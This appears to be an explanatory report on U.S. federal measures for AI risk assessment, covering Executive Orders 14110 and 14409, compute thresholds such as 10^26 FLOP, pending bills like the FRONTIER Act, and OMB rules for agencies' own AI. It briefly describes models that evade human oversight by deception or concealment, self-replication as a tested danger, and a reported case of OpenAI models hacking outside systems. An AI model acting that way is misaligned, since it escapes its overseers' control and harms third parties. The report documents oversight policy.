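# Executive orders and legislation on AI risk assessment in the United States

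## How the federal government makes rules on AI risk

AI risk assessment means finding out whether an AI model can cause serious harm, either before its release or while people are using it. Since 2023, U.S. presidents, federal agencies and Congress have tried to get this done by ordering agencies to assess models, asking companies to allow assessments, and drafting laws that would require them. Most of these efforts concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, made by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

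As of December 2026, Congress has passed no general law that requires developers to test their models for severe risks. Most of what developers do for the federal government in this field is legally voluntary. The binding duties to assess AI fall mainly on federal agencies and cover the systems they use. Several bills in Congress would change this.

### The risks and how to assess them

The federal measures repeatedly address three severe risks: cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, and loss of human control. All three appear in President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023). The order defined a class of large general-purpose models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were models that make it much easier for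 non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, that automatically find and exploit software flaws in a wide range of targets, or that evade human oversight by deception or concealment. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses. This makes sense if safeguards can fail, because the danger then depends on what the model could do without them.

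Later federal lists of AI risks are shorter. In the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the Trump administration asked for tests of cyber and weapons risks, and left the control of AI systems to a research programme. In Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), President Donald Trump asked for a threshold based only on cyber capability. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift from AI safety, such as building human values into a model, to AI security, such as protecting AI from cyberattack.

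Four terms appear in almost every measure. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. For instance, a tester might give a model a hundred programs that each contain a known security flaw and count how many flaws it finds and exploits. Testing in which people act as attackers and look for flaws is usually called red-teaming.

An audit is an outside check of whether a developer's safety practices exist, work and match what the developer says. If a company says it tests every new model for help with biological weapons, an auditor would ask for the test records, check that the tests took place before release, and find out how staff responded to bad results. Auditors often compare the company's conduct with its safety framework, the developer's written plan for assessing severe risks and responding when a model reaches a risk threshold. A framework might commit the company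 to putting certain protections in place before it releases any model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen.

A safety incident is an event in which a model causes serious harm or, in some texts, could have caused it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, mentions a real case in which OpenAI's models began hacking outside systems, months after the company's executives had, according to The New York Times, dismissed internal safety warnings.

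### Four kinds of instrument

A statute is a law that both chambers of Congress pass and the president signs, or that Congress passes over the president's veto. It can bind companies, agencies and individuals. A statute lasts until Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down, unless it includes an expiry date.

An executive order is a signed direction from the president to federal agencies. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, a report written for Congress, notes that neither the Constitution nor any statute defines the term, though presidents have issued such orders since George Washington. An order stays in force after the president who signed it leaves office, but the next president can cancel it with a signature. Richards gives the example of a 1992 order by George H. W. Bush that required most federal contractors to post a notice telling workers that they need not join a union.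 Bill Clinton revoked the order in 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's revocation in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked George W. Bush's order in 2009. A presidential memorandum has the same legal force as an executive order and differs mostly in the rules on publication.

Congress can override an executive order that rests on power it delegated to the president, but the president can veto the override. One study that Richards cites suggests that Congress has modified fewer than 4 per cent of executive orders. Congress can also refuse to fund an order, or write its terms into a statute so that later presidents cannot simply revoke them, as it did with sanctions on Russia.

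Executive orders have limits even over federal agencies. Trump's AI orders end with standard clauses that require agencies to carry them out only as far as Congress has provided money, and that create no right to enforce them in court. A citizen therefore cannot sue an agency merely for skipping an assessment the president ordered. On funding, the Congressional Research Service noted in July 2026 that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the following year to run a cybersecurity clearinghouse that Trump had just told it to form.

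An agency rule can bind private companies if Congress has given the agency power over the matter. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the agency normally publishes a proposal, takes public comments and then issues a final rule, which companies can challenge in court. Repealing a rule requires the same steps, so rules survive changes of president better than executive orders do. An agency memorandum needs no such procedure. The White House budget office, for example, uses memoranda to tell other agencies how to assess the AI they use, and these remain in effect until the office replaces them. They affect companies only indirectly, through the terms agencies put in their contracts.

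NIST, the government's standards institute, made voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to get access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes two weaknesses: the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing, and they left out other frontier developers. Voluntary agreements bind only those who sign them, often only morally, so a company can withdraw. The government can also decline to publish the terms. In September 2026, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to release the framework under which the government reviews frontier models.

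### Why a president needs a statute

The president runs the executive branch and can tell it what to do. To put a legal duty on private companies, however, the president needs authority from the Constitution or an act of Congress.

The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Facing a strike during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the secretary of commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills. The steel companies sued and won. As Richards recounts, the Supreme Court found no statute or clause of the Constitution that authorised the seizure, and concluded that Truman had in effect made a law, which only Congress may do. Congress had considered giving presidents a power of seizure in 1947 but rejected the idea.

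Courts now mostly follow the concurring opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who measured a president's power by what Congress had done. The president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action. When Congress has been silent, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome depends heavily on circumstances. When the president acts against the will of Congress, presidential power is at its "lowest ebb", and courts uphold the action only if the Constitution gives the matter to the president alone.

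No statute authorises the president to order every AI developer to pass a government test before releasing a model. Such an order would at best fall in Jackson's zone of twilight, where the president would have to claim a constitutional power of his own over ordinary commercial conduct. Truman lost in court on such a claim even though he could cite a war. Trump did not try to impose such a requirement in Executive Order 14409, which states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing.

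A president who wants to act on AI risk can look for an existing statute broad enough to allow it. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can put defence contracts ahead of other work and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. Trump used the act in April 2020 to keep meat and poultry plants running during the pandemic, and Biden used it in 2023 to require developers of the largest AI models to report their safety tests. In 2026 the Trump administration used existing law to make Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Such powers can be strong, but Congress wrote them for other purposes, and a court may limit the president to what the statute's wording allows.

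A lasting, general duty to assess risks therefore has to come from Congress. Each Congress sits for two years, and both chambers must pass the same text within that time. Any bill that has not become law by the end lapses, because a newly elected House is legally a new body and does not inherit unfinished bills. A sponsor can reintroduce the same text, but it gets a new number and starts over, without any committee votes it had won. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills on frontier AI as of 4 December 2026, including the FRONTIER Act. One of the three, the SAFE AI Act, is still a discussion draft, which its sponsors have released for comment before formally introducing it. Unless Congress moves unusually fast, all three will have to start afresh in the next Congress.

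### The main bodies

- The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) is the White House budget office, and it sets the rules for how agencies assess their own AI.
- The Commerce Department deals with industry and trade, and houses most of the government's civilian work on testing AI.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of Commerce, writes technical standards and guidance that companies may choose to follow.
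- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST, tests American and foreign models; the law firm Steptoe notes in *National Security and the AI Action Plan* that it has no power to issue regulations.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) is the signals intelligence agency, and its director decides which models pass the classified cyber threshold under Executive Order 14409.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, protects civilian federal networks and can issue binding directives to the agencies that run them.
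- The committees of Congress hold hearings, question officials and companies, and rewrite bills before the full House or Senate votes; the House Science Committee, for instance, follows the work of NIST.

### Changes of policy since 2025

Executive Order 14110 lasted less than fifteen months. On 20 January 2025, the day he took office, Trump revoked it in Executive Order 14148, along with a long list of other presidential actions (*15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, note). The revocation did not cancel the guidance and memoranda that agencies had already issued under Biden's order. Trump addressed these three days later in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He told three White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify any actions that hindered American "global AI dominance". The agencies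 concerned then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so. OMB had 60 days to revise its two memoranda on AI in government, and the advisers had 180 days to write an action plan.

Much of the resulting AI Action Plan of July 2025 concerns deregulation, data centres and exports, but it still provides for testing. The White House recommended that CAISI work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, because it reasoned that American models give a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon have. It also asked for guidelines to help agencies run their own evaluations, and for changes to the government's cyber incident playbooks to account for AI. CAISI had been the Biden administration's AI Safety Institute until Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured and renamed it in June 2025, according to the House Science Committee (2026).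 None of the plan's recommendations put a duty on developers.

In June 2026, Trump's Executive Order 14409 made testing central to policy again by inviting developers to give the government up to 30 days with their most cyber-capable models before other partners get them. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance on the tech*, reports that Trump had recently backed away from an earlier draft order, which was partly inspired by Mythos, a model that its developer, Anthropic, had called too dangerous to release to the public. Cameron sees a fundamental shift from a hands-off policy, whereas the Congressional Research Service sees the same voluntary approach continuing. These views differ less than they seem to, because the administration had plainly become more interested in models before release but had gained no more legal power over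 them. It may since have begun to exercise more control in practice than the law provides for. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill that would require developers to get approval before release, as in effect formalising what the administration already does.

The administration has also asked Congress for legislation. In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The following March the White House (2026) proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator. The three bills of December 2026 would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and would not override stronger state laws.

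Some recent measures use the term "Super Intelligence", or SI, which Trump made the official federal name for AI in September 2026.

| Date | Measure | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Biden orders work on testing guidelines and requires safety reports on the largest models |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Institute | The Commerce Department announces a model-testing unit within NIST |
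| March 2024 | OMB memorandum M-24-10 | OMB sets minimum risk practices for agencies' own AI |
| August 2024 | NIST testing agreements | Anthropic and OpenAI agree to give NIST access to major new models |
| 20 January 2025 | Executive Order 14148 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 |
| 23 January 2025 | Executive Order 14179 | Trump orders a review of actions taken under Biden's order |
| April 2025 | OMB memorandum M-25-21 | OMB replaces M-24-10 |
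| June 2025 | CAISI | Lutnick restructures and renames the AI Safety Institute |
| 23 July 2025 | AI Action Plan | The White House recommends national security testing of frontier models |
| 11 December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Trump seeks one national AI policy in place of differing state laws |
| March 2026 | National Policy Framework for AI | The White House asks Congress to preempt state AI laws |
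| 2 June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | Trump orders classified cyber testing and a voluntary early-access framework |
| 5 June 2026 | National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 | Trump directs national security agencies to speed up their use of AI |
| By 9 July 2026 | Suspension of an Anthropic model | The administration requires Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities |
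| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Six companies sign a pact on internal controls and outside checks |
| Early December 2026 | MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act | Senator Adam Schiff introduces the first; three House members release a draft of the second |
| Early December 2026 | SI Force deadline | A White House task force gives frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors |

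## Deciding which models and developers are covered

A law on AI risk has to define the models or companies it covers. If the definition is too wide, a university lab that adapts a small model has to file the same reports as OpenAI, and if it is too narrow, a dangerous model can reach the public before the government knows about it. American officials and lawmakers have used three criteria: the computing power used to train a model, what the model can do, and the size or spending of the company that makes it.

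### Compute, capability and size

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Its main advantage is that developers can estimate it roughly before training, because they have to secure chips and electricity for a large run months ahead. An outsider with the same records would get about the same number. But compute is only loosely related to how dangerous a model is. A developer could use as much compute to train a model that forecasts the weather as to train one that writes malicious code.

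A capability threshold, such as the classified cyber threshold under Executive Order 14409, covers models based on the dangerous things they can do. If a small company found a cheap way to make a model that is very good at hacking, a capability threshold would cover it and a compute threshold might not. But someone has to test a model to learn whether the law requires a test, and by then the model exists and thieves can steal it. Tests can also miss capabilities, because a model that fails a hacking task may succeed once a more skilled tester gives it better tools. A developer that wants to avoid coverage has little reason to test thoroughly.

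Revenue and spending are the easiest measures to check, because companies already keep accounts. A threshold based on them also spares firms that could not afford to comply. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, defended this approach in a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte. He argued that the bill applies only to "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models and leaves start-ups alone. However, a company's income is a poor guide to how capable its models are, since a laboratory with rich investors and no customers could train a model as capable as Google's.

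### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

Biden's October 2023 order used capability to define the models it was concerned with, which it called "dual-use foundation models", and temporarily used compute to decide who had to report. Besides the dangerous skills described earlier, such a model had to have broad training data and at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. A model without the dangerous skills still counted if someone could easily modify it to have them.

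The reporting duty is in section 4.2 of the order, whose text is in AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), part of an archive of AI laws and policies. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, so the section gives as its purpose the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defence. The secretary of commerce had 90 days to demand continuing reports from companies that were developing these models or had shown an intent to do so. The reports had to cover:

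- the company's current and planned training, and how it protected that training from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the models' weights (the parameters of the trained model), and how the company secured them;
- how the models performed in red-team tests based on NIST guidance, and what the company had done to make them safer.

Until NIST wrote the guidance, companies had to report the results of any tests they had already run on four dangers: help for non-state actors with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Section 4.2 did not expressly order companies to run these tests, so those that had run none had nothing to report. The Commerce Department would learn of a bad result, but the result had no automatic consequence, and the section gave the department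 no power to hold back the model.

A company could not easily tell from the capability definition whether its next model would count. The order therefore told the secretary to set technical conditions, after consulting the secretaries of state, defence and energy and the director of national intelligence, and to update them regularly. Until the secretary did so, the duty applied to:

- any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros);
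- any model that learned mainly from biological sequence data and took more than 10^23 operations;
- any computing cluster in a single data centre with network links of over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

The biological threshold was one-thousandth of the general one. Models of DNA or protein sequences are usually far smaller than chatbots, but some might help a person design a pathogen. The order's full definition would have missed many of them because it required broad training data and a minimum parameter count, neither of which the interim threshold required.

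Section 4.2 also dealt with foreign developers who rent American computers. Under a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, Biden told the secretary to propose rules that would require U.S. cloud providers to identify any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model with potential for cyberattacks, and to report the training run. Until the secretary chose a better test, a model counted if its training took more than 10^26 operations on a cluster of the size described above.

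### How large a model passes 10^26

For most large language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the word fragments that make up the training text. The six is roughly the number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only those active parameters count.

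Suppose a developer trains a model with 500 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens. Training takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the 10^26 threshold. A model with 1 trillion active parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × (10^12) × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above it. Training the first model on about 11 per cent more text would have put it over the threshold while hardly changing its abilities.

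A cluster at the reporting threshold could train a model at the reporting threshold in about a month. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from one another, so a real training run uses only a fraction of a cluster's theoretical maximum. At 40 per cent use, a cluster rated at 10^20 operations per second performs 4 × 10^19, and reaches the model threshold of 10^26 operations after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Such a cluster needs around 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which were among the best available when Biden signed the order. A company with a quarter as many chips could train the same model in about four months, and would have to report the model but not the cluster.

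### The Commerce Department's proposed rule

On 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's deadline, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. In September it published a draft rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would require this reporting regularly.

A company would have to email the bureau every quarter if it planned a training run above 10^26 operations, or a large new cluster, within the next six months. A notice due on 15 April, for example, would cover plans up to 15 October. The bureau would then send detailed questions on the subjects listed in Biden's order, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would get 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven to clarify an unclear one. A company whose plans had ended would have to confirm this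 each quarter for seven quarters.

The bureau left biological models to a separate survey. In its definition of a cluster, it raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second but dropped the condition that the machines be in a single data centre, so a company could not avoid the reporting requirement by splitting a cluster across two sites. It also specified that a multiplication followed by an addition would count as two operations, as in the formula above. Otherwise, two companies could report figures for identical training runs that differed by a factor of two.

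To use the Defense Production Act, the bureau had to connect these reports with the supply of goods for national defence. It argued that makers of aircraft, tanks, satellites and security software were building AI into their products, so the government needed to know whether American companies would supply suitable models and whether those models were reliable and secure against attack. It said the government also needed to prepare the defence industry for enemies who might use similar models to develop weapons. The act lets the president demand information, inspect records and take sworn testimony, including for studies of American industry. These powers are a reasonable basis for requiring companies to answer questions, but would be a weak basis for a rule that stopped them from releasing models.

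The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies passed the thresholds, all well-resourced technology companies, and that reporting would take them about 5,000 hours a year in total. Citing a count by the research group Epoch AI, it noted that "all or virtually all models in use" fell below the compute threshold. In 2024, the 10^26 threshold therefore served as an early warning for the next generation of models. The bureau expected more companies to pass it as the technology advanced, although the secretary could limit the increase by changing the threshold.

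Comments on the proposed rule were due by 11 October 2024. The following month, AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed it as a proposal, and the department had not made it final when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The revocation removed the instruction that the rule was meant to carry out, along with the interim thresholds. It did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could try to use the act in the same way for as long as Congress keeps it in force.

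### Whom the later bills cover

Three later proposals in Congress kept the 10^26 figure but differ over which developers to cover. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) in September 2025. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in June 2026 (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 4 June 2026). Obernolte followed it in July with the narrower *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), whose co-sponsors include Franklin and Trahan.

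| Proposal | Models covered | Developers covered | Higher tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Any AI system above 10^26 operations in training | Anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for use in commerce | None |
| Great American AI Act draft | General-purpose models above 10^26, counting the developer's later fine-tuning | Companies that have trained or begun to train such a model, with revenue above $50 million in the previous calendar year | Large: revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year |
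| FRONTIER Act | General-purpose models above 10^26, counting later fine-tuning | Any entity in commerce that has trained or begun to train such a model | Large: over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending. Very large: over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending |

The Senate bill has the widest reach. A start-up of any size that substantially modified someone else's model above the threshold would be a covered developer and would have to join a government testing programme before releasing the result. This may be deliberate, since a modification can remove a model's safeguards. But the same duty would apply to a start-up that adapted the model to read medical scans.

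The two House texts treat small companies differently from the Senate bill and from each other. If a company has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and earned $30 million in the previous year, the June draft would not cover it, but the FRONTIER Act would place it in at least the lowest tier. If a company earns $100 million a year and has spent $2 billion on AI in three years, the June draft would place it in the lower tier because of its modest revenue, while the FRONTIER Act would count it as large. A company with $600 million in annual revenue and $500 million of AI spending over three years would fall in the June draft's upper tier but would not count as large under the FRONTIER Act.

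The change from revenue alone to revenue and spending makes sense because AI spending is more closely related to the risk. A large retailer might earn far more than an AI laboratory while doing little AI work. The FRONTIER Act counts money spent on developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, whether the company books it as an immediate cost or a long-term investment. It combines the figures for a company and its affiliates, so a developer cannot drop a tier by moving its research into a subsidiary. The calculation repeats on the first day of every month.

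However, a company must pass both tests to move up a tier, which leaves a gap. A laboratory that sold nothing could spend $20 billion on AI and remain in the lowest tier, as long as it had no affiliate with enough revenue. A company with $4 billion in revenue over three years would escape the highest tier whatever it spent. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that each tier adds duties to those of the tiers below it. Companies in the lowest tier mainly have to publish reports on their models and report incidents, those in the large tier also need a safety framework and annual audits, and only those in the very large tier face continuing assessment by licensed outside experts. The sponsors could easily close the gap by letting either high revenue or high spending suffice, although that would bring back the large retailer if it had trained a model above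 the threshold.

None of the three proposals kept Biden's lower threshold for biological models. A specialised biological model trained with 10^24 operations would have exceeded his threshold of 10^23 but would fall below the bills' threshold of 10^26. The House texts also apply only to models with broad training data and general uses, even though both list help with biological weapons among the catastrophic risks they are meant to prevent.

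### The dispute over compute thresholds

Critics of compute thresholds point out that developers keep finding ways to achieve the same ability with less compute. If better methods halved the compute needed every year, matching a model that took 10^26 FLOP would take only 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP three years later. For example, DeepSeek-V3, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in December 2024, performed about as well as leading American models of the time on many tests. It has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the formula above, its main training run took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold.

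Distillation makes the problem worse because it could let a developer produce a capable model that falls under the threshold. The developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one, called the teacher, and the small model picks up many of the teacher's skills at a fraction of the cost. The teacher may have passed 10^26 operations, but the definitions in the House texts do not mention the compute used to train a model's teacher.

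Compute used after the main training run also complicates thresholds. Developers often improve a finished model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer rewards success. Both House texts add this compute to the total, so a model can start below the threshold and later cross it. No training threshold can account for the compute used to run a model. A model with 500 billion active parameters needs about 10^12 operations to write one token, so a million tokens of reasoning on one problem takes about 10^18, or a hundred-millionth of 10^26. This reasoning may let the model solve a problem it failed with less time, but it does not add to the model's training compute.

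These objections are strong against a law that treats every model under 10^26 as safe, but weaker against one that uses compute to choose which developers should give notice. Under the 2024 draft rule, officials would have heard of a training run up to six months before it began, when there was no model whose capabilities could be tested. A new dangerous ability is also likely to appear first in the models of the companies with the most compute, and later in cheaper imitations. Officials who have studied the first such model will know what to look for in the others, but they may have only a few months to study it because distillation is quick.

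A sensible law would therefore use compute to decide which developers to examine early, and add a capability test to catch dangerous models below the threshold. It would also need a way to change the threshold, which the measures handle very differently. Under Biden's order, the secretary of commerce could have tightened or loosened the technical conditions. The Risk Evaluation Act would let the secretary of energy propose an entirely new definition, even one based on capability, but it would take effect only if a joint resolution of Congress approving it became law. The secretary of energy would also have to send Congress, within 360 days, a plan for permanent oversight that accounts for improvements in algorithmic efficiency.

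The FRONTIER Act would have a new under secretary of commerce review its thresholds at least every two years, taking into account inflation, the cost of training, and the efficiency of chips and algorithms. The under secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. Raising them would help if cheaper chips brought many harmless models above 10^26. But if better algorithms made models dangerous at 10^25, Congress would have to amend the law to cover them.

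## How federal agencies assess the AI they use

The current rules for federal agencies depend on what an agency uses AI for, whereas the bills before Congress would select models mainly by training compute. An agency must do a full assessment of a small model that helps decide who gets a pension, but it doesn't have to assess even the largest chatbot if staff only use it to draft press releases.

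### Two statutes and an annual inventory

The duty to assess AI comes from two statutes. Under the AI in Government Act of 2020, OMB must issue guidance on how agencies buy and use AI. Every two years until 2036, agencies must publish plans for following that guidance. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, notes that the guidance must also cover barriers to using AI and ways to deal with discriminatory effects. The Advancing American AI Act, part of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2023, requires agencies to list their uses of AI every year. Trump first ordered such lists in December 2020. Within the limits of these statutes, OMB decides what an assessment must contain.

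The inventory lists uses rather than models, so one chatbot can appear several times. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies describe the problem each AI use is meant to solve, its outputs, its vendor and the data behind it. They also report whether the use involves personal information and which demographic variables, such as age or sex, the model uses. The inventory covers uses that are in development, in trials, in full operation or recently retired.

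Agencies do not have to individually describe 20 kinds of routine use, such as transcribing meetings, writing code or unlocking a phone by face recognition, unless a particular use is high-impact. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies file no inventory, and most basic and applied research is exempt. Agencies can leave an entry out of the public version for legal reasons, but not to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment.

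### Deciding whether a use is high-impact

The rules on assessment are in M-25-21, a memorandum that OMB's director issued in April 2025 under the title *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). The strictest rules apply to high-impact AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. This includes effects on access to jobs, housing, credit and government services, and on critical infrastructure and classified information.

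Vought also listed 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, moving vehicles or robots that could seriously injure people, screening job applicants and deciding claims for benefits. An official who thinks a listed use does not meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who must give OMB the explanation on request. The agency must also publish a summary. A use can still be high-impact if a person approves each decision, which makes sense because people often accept a computer's recommendation without much thought.

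### From testing to shutdown

Before agencies deploy AI for a high-impact use, they must test it in a way that reflects the outcomes they expect in practice, and plan how to reduce the risks. Many agencies rent access to a vendor's model and never see its code or training data, so they have to test it either by sending it questions and studying the answers or by giving the vendor test data and getting the results back. Sending questions is safer, because a vendor that holds the test data could train the model on it. Vought advises agencies to check whether vendors have done this.

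The agency then writes an impact assessment, also before deployment, which must contain:

- the purpose of the AI and its expected benefit compared with the existing process;
- the quality of the data and whether the model suits the task;
- possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and plans to reduce any harm;
- a schedule for reassessment, including after significant changes to the system;
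- the costs and expected savings;
- comments from a reviewer inside the agency who took no part in developing the AI;
- the signature of the official who accepts the risk.

The reviewer can point out gaps but cannot veto the project. Vought also set no maximum error rate, so approval depends heavily on the judgement of the official who signs.

Once the AI is in use, the agency has to keep testing it and have people review it periodically, in case the system, its data or its surroundings change. The agency must also train the staff who operate the AI to interpret its output, and match human oversight to the risk. Where practicable, the system needs a fail-safe that limits serious harm. Vought does not require a person to approve every action, since an automatic safety device may have to act immediately.

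People affected by a decision must be able to get a timely human review and to appeal "when appropriate". An agency can extend an existing appeals process. It must also give users and the public a way to comment where appropriate, and take their comments into account.

Agencies can use AI without following all of these practices in two cases. A pilot is exempt if it is small and short, the chief AI officer certifies it, people can opt in or out where possible, and the agency follows the practices where practicable. For any other use, the chief AI officer can waive one or more practices after finding in writing that compliance would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this decision, must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and must recertify it every year. Vought set no limit on how many times an officer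 can recertify a waiver.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the practices in place for high-impact uses. They must now stop any such use that does not comply, unless it has a waiver or pilot exemption. OMB can ask for the records, but each agency approves its own AI without needing the agreement of any outside body.

### Changes from the 2024 memorandum

M-25-21 kept much of M-24-10, its predecessor under Biden. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* takes that view in its title. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) also finds similar elements in the two memos, but describes M-25-21 as a more flexible model that leaves more to each agency. Waivers predate M-25-21 too, since OMB's *2024 Guidance for AI Use Case Inventories* already required agencies to report them.

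Some changes reduced protection. M-24-10 had separate categories for AI that affected rights and AI that affected safety, and presumed that a listed use was covered if the AI would control or significantly influence the outcome. Under M-25-21, the AI has to be a principal basis for the outcome, which is harder to meet. Vought also dropped a duty to notify people when AI use led to an adverse decision about them. People who do not know that a model was involved can still appeal, but they are unlikely to argue that it made a mistake.

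### What agencies require of vendors

An agency cannot properly assess a model it buys unless the seller cooperates. Vought therefore recommended contracts that provide for continued testing, document a model's known limits and the source of its training data, and stop vendors from training commercial products on government data without permission. A companion memorandum, M-25-22, applies this approach to purchasing. According to Biometric Update's *Trump administration announces overhaul of federal AI policy*, an agency planning to buy AI must bring together staff from fields such as law, IT, procurement, privacy and civil liberties to evaluate its likely effects. For a high-impact use, the contract must let the agency carry out the required practices.

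In December 2025, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04) added requirements for large language models. It followed an executive order against what Trump called "woke AI", and requires vendors to supply models that are truthful and politically neutral. Agencies must obtain a vendor's acceptable use policy, documents describing the model, instructions for users and a way to report bad outputs. They can also ask how the developer trained and tested the model. M-26-04 gives the government more information about frontier models, but it does not require tests for cyberattack or biological weapons risks. It also does not change how AI is regulated outside government.

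The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates standing contracts that other agencies can buy from, published a draft of its own AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March 2026. Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026) identifies six main duties in the draft, beginning with a duty to disclose the AI systems a contractor uses to do the work, and notes that GSA could add the clause to existing contracts as well as new ones. According to Robles's *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (2026), GSA then made some changes that industry groups had requested and set the language to take effect on 19 October.

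An agency that does not secure a right in the contract may find it hard to get later. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) urged agencies to collect and apply lessons from earlier purchases. In one of its cases, recounted in Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*, Federal Emergency Management Agency officials could not share some of a mapping model's output with federal and state partners because the agency had not obtained the data rights when it awarded the contract. An agency that does not secure testing rights could likewise lose the chance to run its own tests. FAS found that agencies and vendors struggle to tell when in a purchase to assess risk, and the number of rules adds to the difficulty. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (September 2025) identified 94 AI-related requirements in federal laws, orders and guidance.

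### An example: disability benefits

Suppose the Social Security Administration wants to buy a model that reads medical records and predicts whether a claimant meets the legal definition of disability. The agency would first enter the use in its inventory as "pre-deployment". It would name the vendor, describe the prediction, and disclose that the model handles personal information and uses the claimant's age. Deciding benefit claims is on Vought's list, so the agency would have to presume the use is high-impact.

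The vendor refuses to share its code, so the agency tests the model on 10,000 closed claims that the vendor has never seen. After all appeals, 4,000 of these claimants had won benefits. The model recommends denying 400 of them. If human examiners had at first denied 800 of the same 4,000 people, the model would make half as many wrongful denials. The agency would still need to check how many of the other 6,000 claims the model would wrongly approve. It should also check whether the 400 wrongful denials fall mostly on people with one type of condition, such as chronic pain, which often does not show up on scans.

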